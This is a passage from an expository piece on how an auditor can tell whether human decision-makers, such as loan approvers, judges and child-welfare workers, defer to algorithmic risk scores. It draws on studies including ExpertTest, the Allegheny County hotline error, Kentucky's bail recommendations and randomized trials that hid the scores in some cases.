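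The physicians did well in these pairs even though their decisions were correct for only 55% of patients overall. Admitting everyone with a score above 0 would have been correct for 53% of patients. Raising the threshold to 1 would have increased this to 60%, and raising it to 7 would have increased it to 79%. An auditor who compared only these accuracy figures might conclude that the physicians added nothing.

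Accuracy is also an unfair standard here, since physicians admit many patients to avoid sending home the few who are in danger. The physicians admitted 99% of the patients who went on to have an adverse outcome, while applying the threshold of 7 would have meant admitting 73% of them.

Alur and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have known, for example, which patients were taking blood thinners. These drugs can make bleeding worse, but the score doesn't take them into account, and a hospital's records may not mention them. A physician can ask the patient. ExpertTest can show that the decisions contained some information about outcomes beyond the nine inputs, but it can't identify which information mattered.

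This finding doesn't show how much the physicians relied on the score. Physicians who never looked at it could have produced the same result by questioning every patient, and so could physicians who almost always followed it and departed from it only when a patient mentioned blood thinners. ExpertTest doesn't use a record of what was on the screen because it tests only whether decisions carry extra information.

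The result also describes the physicians as a group, so a few skilful ones could account for it while the others added nothing. *Man and machine* reports a similar finding among judges, a subset of whom outperformed algorithmic recommendations. If there are enough cases, the test is worth repeating for each approver.

### Choosing the pairs

An auditor can pair cases on the score S alone or on S and everything else in the log, X. Pairing on S alone tests the noise claim directly. Pairing on both is stricter, because approvers then get no credit for noticing something the lender had already recorded. In the emergency-room study, pairing on the score alone gave similar p-values: 0.043 with 100 pairs, 0.004 with 250 and below 0.001 with 500.

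Close matches are essential. If a pair consists of a slightly sicker patient and a slightly healthier one, a physician who knows only the recorded inputs will tend to get it right, and the test will mistake this for private information. Alur and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of a false positive at significance level α:

P(false positive) ≤ α + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ + 1/(K + 1)

L is the number of pairs and K is the number of swapped datasets. If the physician had no extra information, the decisions in a pair of identical cases would be equally likely to be the other way round, and ε measures how far the worst-matched pair is from that even chance. When all pairs are identical, ε is 0 and the limit is barely above α. But if ε is 0.01 and there are 100 pairs, the middle term of the formula adds 0.63, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

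The researchers demonstrated this problem in simulations of 500 cases with three inputs and an expert who had no private information. When they forced all 500 cases into pairs, the test wrongly found expertise every time. In the emergency-room study, the two patients in each of the first 1,000 pairs matched exactly on all nine inputs, but those in 265 of the full 1,808 pairs did not. The 500-pair result is therefore more trustworthy than the 1,808-pair result, although it uses fewer patients.

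### Advisers at a university

ExpertTest assumes that a decision doesn't change the outcome it is meant to predict, which is often false. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to advisers at Georgia State University, whose job was to improve students' results. The advisers had access to a tool that predicted academic risk, met students regularly and recorded which of 20 listed actions they took, such as recommending a schedule or referring a student to career counselling.

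The researchers studied 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They paired students with similar characteristics at enrolment and swapped the advisers' actions between them. The outcomes were a high average grade that semester and enrolment in the next one. Because advisers may direct help towards struggling students, the researchers also ran each test in reverse to detect actions that predicted worse outcomes.

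After correction for the number of tests, five of the 20 types of action significantly predicted grades or enrollment. Developing a degree plan predicted high grades, and recommending a schedule predicted staying enrolled. Telling a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule and warning about slow progress towards a degree predicted lower grades. These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the data, or 67%. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that this share of actions was potentially targeted with information unavailable to an algorithm.

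The word "potentially" matters because the 67% includes every recorded use of the five actions, even though recommending a schedule was a default step for most students. A link between an action and an outcome can also have several explanations. A warning might discourage a student, or it might go to someone who was already failing. A student who asks for next semester's schedule probably intends to return regardless of what the adviser recommends.

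The researchers prove that nobody can settle this from the recorded inputs, actions and outcomes alone. They construct two causal models that produce the same data, but only in one does the adviser choose well because of an unrecorded fact about the student that influences both the action and the outcome. The other model has no such fact. They therefore regard a significant result as necessary for expertise, given enough data and some standard assumptions, but not sufficient.

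The researchers read the advisers' notes. Advisers had usually told students to make an appointment because the students had missed one or never booked one. This supports the explanation that the students who got this advice were already at risk, rather than being harmed by it. In notes about other actions, advisers mentioned a health condition, family pressure or a plan to transfer, which would be hard for an algorithm to find in administrative records.

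The result also calls for caution because the inputs described students when they enrolled and left out their later grades, which the university had on file. An adviser who warned a student because of last semester's grades would appear to have private information, even though an algorithm could have used the same grades. The matches were also only approximate, which makes false positives more likely. An auditor of loan approvals should include everything the lender knew on the day of the decision. Otherwise, approvers who used information already in the file will appear to have private information.

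The original risk predictions were unavailable to the researchers, so the study can't show how closely advisers followed them.

### Outcomes for approved cases only

A more basic problem with loan approvals is that refused applicants have no outcome Y. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which cases get an outcome, or label. Alur and colleagues give college admissions as another example, since a college sees results only for the applicants it admits.

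Their emergency-room study largely avoided the problem. Patients whom physicians sent home could return, and the hospitals recorded these returns. For admitted patients, a specialist usually decided whether to treat the bleeding urgently, so the emergency physician's choice didn't determine the outcome. Some errors remained, because a patient who went to a hospital outside the network would look like someone who had recovered.

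The standard version of ExpertTest doesn't work for loans. It compares the outcomes of pairs in which the approver granted one loan and refused the other, but a refused applicant has no outcome. Office A and Office B each have 816 refusals, and neither has a usable pair.

Filling the gap by assuming that everyone refused would have defaulted guarantees a result in the approvers' favour, because it makes every refusal correct by definition. If the approved applicant in a pair repaid, the approver got the pair right, and if the approved applicant defaulted, both applicants have the same outcome and the pair doesn't count. Even an approver who decided at random would therefore get every counted pair right and appear to be an expert.

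An auditor can still check the 24 loans that approvers in each office granted despite a recommendation to refuse, by comparing actual defaults with the number the model predicted, as in the earlier example of loans granted after a phone call. If the model predicts 7 defaults among the 24, and 2 occur in Office A and 7 in Office B, only Office A's approvers seem to have known something useful. The auditor can't make this comparison for the 40 applicants whom each office refused against the recommendation, because they have no loans to default on.

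The predicted rate is uncertain. The lender has approved few applicants with scores of 70 or more, so the model's predictions for them rest on little data or on assumptions about refused applicants. Retraining the model may not help. If approvers accept only the safest high-scoring applicants, a model trained on the approved loans will rate all high-scoring applicants as fairly safe, and the lender may then relax its cut-off and approve people the approvers would have refused.

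An auditor can also compare lenient and strict approvers, if the lender assigns applications to them at random. For example, a lenient approver and a strict one might each decide 10,000 applications. The lenient approver grants 9,000 loans, of which 900 default. The auditor removes the 1,000 of these loans with the riskiest scores, which leaves 8,000 loans and 700 defaults. The strict approver also grants 8,000 loans, but only 600 default. The strict approver's extra refusals avoided more defaults than refusals based on the score would have, which suggests that this approver used relevant information besides the score. The comparison does not work if the lender gives the hardest applications to its most experienced staff, because the approvers' applicants then differ from the start.

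## Why close agreement may not be deference

Approvers whose decisions closely match the scores might have made the same decisions without them, even if nothing else in the log helps predict those decisions. A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, shows how this can happen.

### Two routes from the file to the decision

The diagram for an approval has four arrows:

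- X → S, because the model computes the score from the recorded case data
- X → D, because the approver reads the file
- U → D, because the approver learns things that the log doesn't hold
- S → D, if the approver takes the score into account.

Deference requires the model's score (S) to influence the approver's decision (D). But S would still predict D without that influence, because the applicant's recorded data (X) affects both. For example, heavy debts raise an applicant's risk score and also put off an approver who has never seen the score. Unrecorded information (U) can add to this confounding, since an applicant who mentions a lost job on the phone may also have missed payments, which are part of X.

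*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses a similar diagram to study whether predictions about people change what happens to them. In its lending example, a borrower with a high predicted risk gets a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The borrower's finances affect default both directly and through the prediction, just as the file can affect an approver's decision both directly and through the score.

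### Experts who saw no score

The information in a file can strongly influence an expert's decision even without a model's score. Psychologists found this when they fitted simple formulas to the judgements of experts who had no score to follow.

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) reports on two people who each rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information. A weighted sum of the nine correlated 0.948 with one rater's judgements and 0.829 with the other's, where 1 is a perfect match. When the raters judged the same profiles again several days later, the reliability of their ratings was only 0.876 and 0.836.

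*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists, who judged from 11 questionnaire results whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. A weighted sum of the 11 results correlated about 0.77 with a typical psychologist's ratings, even though clinicians believed that the task required interpreting the results as a pattern.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarises the closest example to loan approvals, a 1976 study by Libby. In Libby's study, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and formulas fitted to their judgements classified 72% correctly. Despite this similar accuracy, the officers and the formulas may have disagreed about individual firms.

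A scoring model with similar weights could therefore agree closely with experts who never saw its output. Agreement would probably be weaker in a real lending office, because these experts worked only from the numbers in the formula, while an approver can also phone the applicant.

In the same research, Hoffman warns against treating a well-fitting formula as a description of how someone thinks. He points out that √(a² + b² + 2ab) equals a + b when both numbers are positive, so different-looking formulas can make identical predictions. Even if a formula predicted perfectly, he writes, "one cannot conclude that the mental process has been 'discovered'". He called such formulas paramorphic, a term from mineralogy, where two crystals can share a chemical composition but differ in structure. Hoffman's formula predicted one rater's judgements better than the other's, but that rater's own account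 of which information mattered matched the formula less well.

In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer programmed a computer with 11 decision rules and analysed its decisions as if a person had made them. One rule multiplied two inputs, but its decisions had a correlation of 0.88 with the results of a formula that only added them. Someone who didn't know the rule could easily have concluded that the computer was adding.

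Researchers can also misread why a formula works. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, returns to a 1971 study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. A formula fitted to the admissions committee's judgements had predicted students' later ratings better than the committee did (correlations of 0.25 and 0.19). Dawes had attributed this to the formula keeping the committee's sound principles and removing the effects of fatigue and boredom. But formulas with random weights, all in the right direction, did even better, with an average correlation of 0.39. The fitted formula's success was therefore poor evidence that it had captured the committee's expertise.

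### Two histories that end at 98.4%

Approvers in Offices A and B now agree with the model in 98.4% of cases, but to tell whether they are deferring to it, we need to know how often they would have agreed without seeing the score. Suppose the lender first ran the model in the background for 4,000 applications in one office, without showing approvers the scores. The table gives two possible histories, assuming the only later change was that the scores appeared on the screen.

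| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the score hidden | 3,840 of 4,000 (96%) | 3,360 of 4,000 (84%) |
| Agreement with the score displayed | 3,936 of 4,000 (98.4%) | 3,936 of 4,000 (98.4%) |
| Disagreements before and after | 160 and 64 | 640 and 64 |
| Decisions per 4,000 that the display changed | 96 to 224 (2.4% to 5.6%) | 576 to 704 (14.4% to 17.6%) |

The last row is a range because the totals don't show which decisions changed. In History 1, the display may have changed 96 decisions, removing 96 disagreements and leaving the other 64 in place. Or it may have changed 224, removing all 160 disagreements and creating 64 new ones, perhaps because some approvers distrusted the model and went against it.

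In History 1, most of the agreement existed before anyone saw a score. In History 2, showing the scores changed at least one decision in seven. An auditor who had only the final agreement rate couldn't distinguish the two histories.

Deference could still be widespread in History 1. If the display only moved approvers towards the recommendation, they switched to it in 96 of the 160 cases (60%) where they would otherwise have disagreed. They may also have stopped reading files once the scores appeared. This would barely show in the log, because the model usually recommends what they would have decided anyway. The range in the table counts decisions that the actual scores changed, but deference depends on what approvers would have done with different scores.

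History 2 is more suspicious, but a real lender may have changed other things when it introduced the scores, such as its staff or lending policy. Some approvers may also have reread the file because a score surprised them and found a debt they had missed. The score would have changed their decision, but if it had been wrong, the same check might well have led them to reject it.

### Other reasons for agreement

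A lender that never ran its model in the background has no earlier agreement rate to compare with the current one. Its auditor can still look for specific causes of agreement, though each needs a different check.

A model may agree closely with approvers because it learned from their past decisions. Goldberg quotes a description of a 1965 method in which a computer learns to predict an institution's past decisions and then makes new ones. If the original decision-makers shared a misconception, the computer would copy it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes using past decisions more selectively. Its model for a child-abuse hotline learns from call workers' decisions where the workers seem consistent, and from later outcomes in other cases. Workers may agree with such a model because it imitates them,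 which makes deference look more common than it is. The auditor should ask the developers what the model learned to predict, and then run it on cases that were decided before its launch and weren't used for training. Later decisions are a poor substitute because earlier scores may already have influenced them.

A written policy can have the same effect. If a lender tells both its developers and its approvers to treat repayments above 40% of income as a serious concern, the model and the approvers will often agree because of the policy. Removing cases decided by a fixed rule doesn't solve this, because softer guidance also shapes decisions. The auditor can compare agreement in cases the policy covers with agreement in cases it doesn't. The auditor can also examine the weeks between a policy change and the next model update. Approvers who keep following the score when it conflicts with the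 new policy are unlikely to be applying the policy themselves.

Easy cases inflate agreement as well. Rorer notes that very different decision rules give the same result for applicants whose indicators are all strong or all weak. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that hotline workers on night or weekend shifts may get very different calls than their colleagues do. Suppose two approvers both agree with the model in 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones. If nine in ten of the first approver's cases are easy and nine in ten of the second's are hard, their overall rates will be 97.1% and 81.9%. The first will look much more deferential, though the two behave identically. The auditor should compare approvers within the same queue and the same range of scores.

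Differences in strictness can bias the result in either direction. Imagine a lenient approver who approves 95% of applicants and a strict one who approves 30%, neither of whom looks at the score. The lender sends 80% of the recommended approvals to the lenient approver and 80% of the recommended refusals to the strict one. Together they approve 82% of the recommended approvals and 43% of the recommended refusals, so the way the lender allocates cases makes the score seem to influence their decisions. Random allocation would remove this false link, but a strict approver who did consult the score would still refuse many recommended approvals and might look independent for that reason. To detect either problem, the auditor can compare the scores that different approvers receive and then test each approver separately.

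Changes over time can also create a false link between the model's scores and approvers' decisions. Suppose the model recommends refusing 10% of 1,000 applicants in the spring, and approvers refuse 10% regardless of the score. By the autumn, the economy has worsened and the lender has tightened its cut-off. The model now recommends refusing 40% of another 1,000 applicants, and approvers refuse 40%, again regardless of the score. Across both seasons, approvers refuse 34% of recommended refusals and 22% of recommended approvals, although the score made no difference in either. The auditor should test each version of the model and each cut-off separately, and divide the periods further if the caseload changed within them.

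Finally, the auditor may receive only escalated cases, which the lender sent for a second check. Suppose the model recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 applicants. Approvers can't see the score and want to refuse 20% of applicants whatever the model recommends. The lender escalates every case that either the model or the approver would refuse.

| Recommendation | All cases | Approver would refuse | Escalated cases | Approver would refuse |
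|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 200 | 40 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Approve | 800 | 160 (20%) | 160 | 160 (100%) |

In the escalated cases, approvers seem to do the opposite of what the model recommends, because a recommended approval gets into the sample only if the approver objects to it. Real deference could go unnoticed in these cases. An auditor who received only the other 640 would make the opposite mistake and infer deference that may not exist, since the model and the approver agree on all of them.

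Statisticians call escalation a collider here because both the recommendation and the approver's view affect it. Controlling for a collider creates bias, so *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) advises using knowledge of the subject to choose which variables to include. An auditor should therefore ask for records of every case the lender could have escalated and the reason for each escalation, and shouldn't routinely add an "escalated" column to the full model.

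### Deference that looks like independence

Office B's 64 overrides could be slips by approvers who otherwise follow every score. Goldberg lists boredom, fatigue, illness and distractions among the reasons an expert may judge the same case differently on different days. Dawes adds that an average applicant can look weak after several excellent ones. Alur and colleagues cite a study in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team.

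Moods like these can even make a deferential approver fail the sufficiency test. If an approver refuses more people on the Monday after a defeat and follows the score for the rest of the week, the day of the week will help predict the overrides. The full model will then beat the score-only model, even though the approver hasn't considered anyone's file more carefully.

A missing attribute can be just as misleading. Suppose the approver's screen also shows warnings from a fraud model, the log doesn't record them, and the approver obeys both models. The fraud model often flags applicants with new bank accounts. The log does contain the age of each account, so the full model will use it to predict the approver's refusals. The approver will then appear to weigh up the file, despite only obeying two models. To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs to know everything the screen displayed.

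The same thing can happen if the log stores the score imprecisely. If an approver saw a score of 71 but the log holds only the band "60 to 79", an analyst can't tell from the band whether the model recommended refusal. The rest of the file helps the analyst reconstruct the exact score and so predict the decision. Even an approver who followed every score would therefore seem to use other information.

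### Why control variables don't settle the matter

A common way to control for confounding is to compare cases that have the same recorded data but different scores. If the model computes the score only from those data, no such cases exist, because the same data always produce the same score.

This breaks an assumption called positivity. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) defines it as the requirement that the action under study have a non-zero probability for every combination of confounding variables that occurs. The paper distinguishes deterministic violations from those that arise by chance. A log might by chance contain no self-employed applicants with scores above 70, and a longer log could fill that gap. But if a model always gives a particular file a score of 20, no amount of data from that model will show how approvers respond to the same file with a score of 90.

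Regression can't fill the gap either. Suppose that a risk score is the sum of an applicant's points for debt and for missed payments. An analyst might model an approver's inclination to refuse as

inclination = w × score + (1 − w) × (debt points + missed-payment points)

If w is 1, the approver relies entirely on the score, and if w is 0, the approver ignores it. But the score equals the sum in the second bracket, so every value of w gives the same predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove more generally that if a fixed formula computes predictions from the recorded data, those data can't separate the effect of the predictions from the direct effect of their inputs without further assumptions. In their simulations with census income data, when they couldn't separate the two effects, adding the old model's predictions as an input made their forecasts worse once a new model replaced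 the old one.

Statistical software may still report a precise effect for the score if the score is a complicated function of the file but the regression allows only simple effects for everything else. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that such an estimate can be right under certain assumptions. For example, if the score rises along a curve as debt grows, and people's direct response to debt follows a straight line, any curve in the results must come from the score. They think it is reasonable to expect such differences in shape. The assumption is less safe for approvers, because they are judging the same risk of default that the model predicts, and either assessment of risk may rise sharply once debt passes a certain level.

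If the auditor controls for all the model's inputs, there are no differences in score left to study. Controlling for only some of them doesn't solve the problem. If the auditor controls only for income and debt, applicants with the same values will still have different scores, perhaps because some have missed payments. But the approver may have seen the missed payments too and responded to them directly, so the comparison is still confounded.

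An auditor can check for this problem by predicting the score from the rest of the data. *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends this kind of check and warns that an R² near 1, where the other variables explain almost all the variation in the score, indicates a violation of positivity. The prediction method has to be flexible, because a simple formula may fail to reproduce a complicated score. Even a low R² doesn't rule out the problem, because the model may use a credit bureau's report that is missing from the log but was available to the approver.

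Even a clearly nonzero weight for the score in a regression wouldn't show that approvers used it. Hoffman gives an example in which a predictor has a weight of −0.566 because it helps to correct another predictor, and it would have that weight even if the judge had never seen it. He proposes multiplying each weight by the predictor's correlation with the judgements, which reduces this one to zero. That correction can't identify a score that approvers never saw, because a score can correlate strongly with their decisions whether or not they see it.

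When positivity fails badly, *Regression and Causality* (2020) suggests changing the question or the population, since little else can be done. For an auditor, this usually means looking for a smaller group in which to estimate deference, such as applicants affected by a scoring error, rather than estimating it across all 4,000 cases.

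## Isolating the effect of the score: errors, cut-offs and hidden scores

An auditor can test for deference only where the displayed score differed for a reason unrelated to the applicant. If a software fault showed 500 instead of 641 for some applications like application 1047, and approvers refused most of those but accepted most of the similar ones that correctly showed 641, the displayed score must have caused the difference.

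Each design in the table below tests for a difference of this kind. For the test to work, whatever made the displays differ must be unrelated to the applicants and must affect decisions only through what the approver saw. If either condition fails, the comparison is confounded again.

| Design | What differs between comparable cases | What the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental error | The score displayed | The wrong scores and a way to recalculate the right ones |
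| Cut-off | The recommendation, though the scores are nearly equal | Exact scores and every cut-off it has used |
| Hidden score | Whether the approver sees a score at all | Software that hides the score at random |
| Two models | Which of two sound scores the approver sees | A second model that is about as accurate |
| Blind decision | Whether the person deciding the file had the score | A record of decisions made without the score |
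| Planted error | The score displayed, wrong on purpose | Test files that belong to no current applicant |

### Scores that were wrong by accident

A fault like this occurred in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where people phone a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate. From August 2016, a model gave them a risk score between 1 and 20 for most reports. For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers sometimes saw a wrong score, usually close to the right one.

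De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done up to December 2017. They removed reports that had no score, that the county was legally required to investigate, or that were about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals.

Workers didn't follow the displayed score blindly, or they would have screened in the same share of reports at a given displayed score whether that score was right or wrong. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that the fault had scored too low and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been sound. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families in this band whose scores were too low, against 15% of the rest. Workers were worse at spotting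 scores that were too high, except in the highest band.

This rules out blind following but doesn't measure how far the score influenced workers, because the families compared had the same displayed score. A closer test compares families who should have had the same score but didn't. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for the riskiest reports, which the software was supposed to flag as "mandatory", meaning that a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers screened in roughly the same share of these reports whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed risk was more than 12 points too low.

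Taken alone, that evidence suggests the score had no influence, which is hard to reconcile with a second result. Workers screened in 58% of such reports before the county introduced the model and 71% afterwards, while the rate for all reports stayed around 45%. The researchers knew of no change in policy or in the type of calls that would explain the rise. Perhaps few reports had large errors, so a moderate effect of the wrong scores was hard to detect. Or perhaps workers learned from using the model which family histories to look for, and then found them in the records even when the score did not reflect them.

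The workers did not follow the flag automatically. They screened in 66% of the reports that the screen flagged as mandatory, and 57% when the flag was a mistake.

The fault wasn't random, which limits what researchers can learn from it. A zero can only be wrong for a family that has something on record, so families whose scores were too low had histories that others lacked. Workers could also look up those histories, because the county's records system still held the correct data. A lender's approvers might have no other source to check. If the same faulty income figure feeds the model and appears in the file, an approver who follows the score is misinformed rather than careless.

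*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that mistakes in calculating the sentences that guidelines recommended affected the sentences that judges imposed. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges were more willing to follow a mistake towards leniency for violent offences than one towards severity. An auditor should therefore analyse scores that were too high separately from those that were too low.

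The most useful fault for an auditor is one that affected applications for an arbitrary reason, such as the day they arrived. Suppose a lender's link to the credit bureau fails for two days, and the model gives 50 creditworthy applicants scores below the cut-off. Approvers accept 20 of them (40%). In the weeks before and after, they accept 97% of applicants with scores in the range these 50 should have received. This suggests that the wrong scores changed about 57% of these decisions. That estimate is too high if the screen also showed an empty credit report, since approvers may have refused some applicants for that reason. It is too low if someone warned approvers about the fault on the second day.

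### Either side of a cut-off

Lenders can't schedule accidents, but most of them have a cut-off, and a cut-off turns a tiny difference in score into a different recommendation. At a cut-off of 620, applicants with 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, yet the model recommends refusing one and approving the other. Regression discontinuity is a method of using this to estimate the recommendation's effect:

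1. Plot the approval rate against the score.
2. Fit one line to the cases just below the cut-off and another to those just above it.
3. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

If nothing else changes at that point, the gap is the effect of the recommendation on applicants near the cut-off.

In Offices A and B, where a high score means a high risk, approvers would accept about 99% of applicants who score 69 and 3% of those who score 70, if overrides are spread evenly across the scores. A one-point difference in risk can't justify that gap, so near the cut-off the approvers in both offices must be following the recommendation or a rule with the same threshold. But the auditor would learn little about how approvers decide on applicants who score 95, whom they might well refuse on the file alone.

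Approvers may be relying on the score even if there is no gap in approval rates at the cut-off. An approver who looks only at the score and grows steadily more reluctant as the risk rises would treat 69 and 70 almost alike. Regression discontinuity compares cases with nearly identical scores on either side of the cut-off, so it can detect the influence of the recommendation but not that of the score itself.

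The method also fails if something else changes at the cut-off. A lender might ask for another document from everyone who falls short, or send their files to a senior approver. A clerk who knows the cut-off might re-enter an applicant's income until the score passes. The auditor can check for these problems by looking for an unusual number of cases just on the passing side and comparing the recorded data of applicants on both sides.

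### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Albright had to deal with several such changes in a study of bail. After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. During the study period, March 2011 to June 2013, a checklist gave each defendant 0 to 24 points. The officer told the judge only whether the defendant was labelled low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011 a new law began recommending release without money bail, the lenient decision, for defendants labelled low or moderate. A judge could depart from this recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

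Among about 131,000 cases, judges after the change were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the line between moderate and high than just above it. This difference can't all be attributed to the recommendation, because the label changes at the same line and the share of defendants with a previous felony conviction rises from about 40% to 60%. On a scale with so few points, people one point apart can differ in ways that matter to a judge.

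Albright therefore measured the gap at the same cut-off before the law, when judges could hear the label but got no recommendation, and found 6.5 points. Subtracting this from the later gap leaves about 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

One confounder remained. The law also obliged judges to consider the label, which some hadn't been doing. To estimate how many, Albright turned to the line between low and moderate, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges had used the label in a fraction ω of cases before the law, the earlier gap should be ω times the later one, so

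ω = 7.9 ÷ 9.9 ≈ 0.80

The 6.2 points may thus include some effect of the label in the other 20% of cases. If L is the label's effect at the line between moderate and high, the recommendation's effect is 6.2 − 0.20 × L. Because the gap before the law was 6.5 points, L is at most 8.1 points, so the recommendation's effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges were lenient with only 16% of defendants just above the line, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these marginal cases. These figures come from the April 2025 version of the paper, and earlier drafts have different ones.

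The label and the recommendation thus each influenced judges. This matters to an auditor because a lender's screen often shows a number, a colour and the word "refuse" together, and the word may influence approvers more than the number does. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame, since a judge who follows it can point to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. This fits the results for the most obviously safe defendants, those charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the label, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

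Kentucky also shows that frequent overrides do not prove independence. The law raised the share of lenient decisions across all low-risk and moderate-risk cases by about 15 points, from 31%. It therefore changed roughly one decision in seven, even though judges still demanded money in more than half of the cases in which it recommended against doing so.

### Showing the score in some cases and hiding it in others

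A lender can also create the difference itself with a hidden-score trial, in which the model scores every application but the software randomly selects which scores approvers see. Random selection makes the two groups of applicants alike on average, in both unrecorded information (U) and recorded case data (X). The auditor can then compare how often decisions match the model's recommendation when the score is shown and when it is hidden.

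Suppose approvers agree with the recommendation in 196 of 200 cases with the score shown (98%) and in 180 of 200 with it hidden (90%). The gap is 8 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

√(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.023

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 3 to 13 points. Showing the score very probably raised agreement, but the auditor can't tell whether the effect was small or large.

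Eight points may sound modest, but 10 was the most the gap could have been, because approvers without the score already agreed in 90% of cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, use a more revealing measure, which they call responsiveness: the probability that a judge follows the recommendation when the judge's own decision would have been different. If seeing the score never pushes anyone away from the recommendation, then

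responsiveness = (agreement shown − agreement hidden) ÷ (1 − agreement hidden)

Here that is 0.08 ÷ 0.10, or 80%. Approvers gave way in eight out of ten cases in which they would have disagreed.

Researchers have run experiments of this kind in American courts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported early results from Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person must pay cash bail or can leave on a signature bond, a written promise to return. The Public Safety Assessment is a set of risk scores calculated from age and criminal history, which are used to produce a recommendation. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit.

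The trial assigned cases from 2017 to 2019, and the early results cover 1,891 people. The judge granted signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people without a printout and 705 of the 948 with one. Imai and colleagues concluded that the printout had little overall effect on decisions.

The printout had more effect on who got the bonds. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated version of the same data. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 659 cases without the printout (69.9%) and in 716 with it (75.5%), a gap of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. The printout seems to have moved some people from cash bail to a bond and about as many from a bond to cash bail. An auditor who checked only whether a score had changed the approval rate would have missed this.

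*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the trial, confirms that decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it wasn't. But new crimes, missed court dates and days in jail hardly changed. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

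A second trial used the same assessment in four Utah counties, where judges decide from the file without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases and found that judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases where the assessment was hidden and 46.1% of all cases where it was shown. The agreement rates below also count as disagreements the few cases in which judges were more lenient than the assessment.

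| Trial | Agreement, hidden | Agreement, shown | Gap (points) | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented lender | 90% | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Dane County | 69.9% | 75.5% | 5.6 | 19% |
| Utah | 42.3% | 48.3% | 6.0 | 10% |

The gaps are similar, but the invented approvers were four to eight times as responsive to the recommendation as the judges. If the display also led some people to decide against the recommendation, the true responsiveness is higher than the table shows. The judges' figures fit the conclusion of *Man and machine* that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

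In both courts the display showed the score along with the criminal history used to calculate it, so some of the effect may come from having that history summarised on one sheet. A lender that wants to measure the effect of the score should hide only the score.

### Influence that agreement doesn't reveal

Showing people a score can change their decisions without bringing them closer to the score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, in which teams of social workers decided which reports about children to investigate. For households chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20. The sample included 4,681 children. The teams' notes mention the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

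Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. The effect on a broader index of harm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams with access chose different children to investigate, but they investigated no more families overall and no more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that access to the score led them to talk more about factors the score left out, such as family structure and recent changes at home.

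If a lender's trial had this result, the agreement rates might be the same with and without the score, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that approvers ignored it. Counting every changed decision as deference would be just as wrong, because these teams used the score as a reason to examine the file more closely. The auditor should therefore also compare which applicants approvers accept in each group, how long they spend on each file and which documents they open.

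### How a hidden-score trial can mislead

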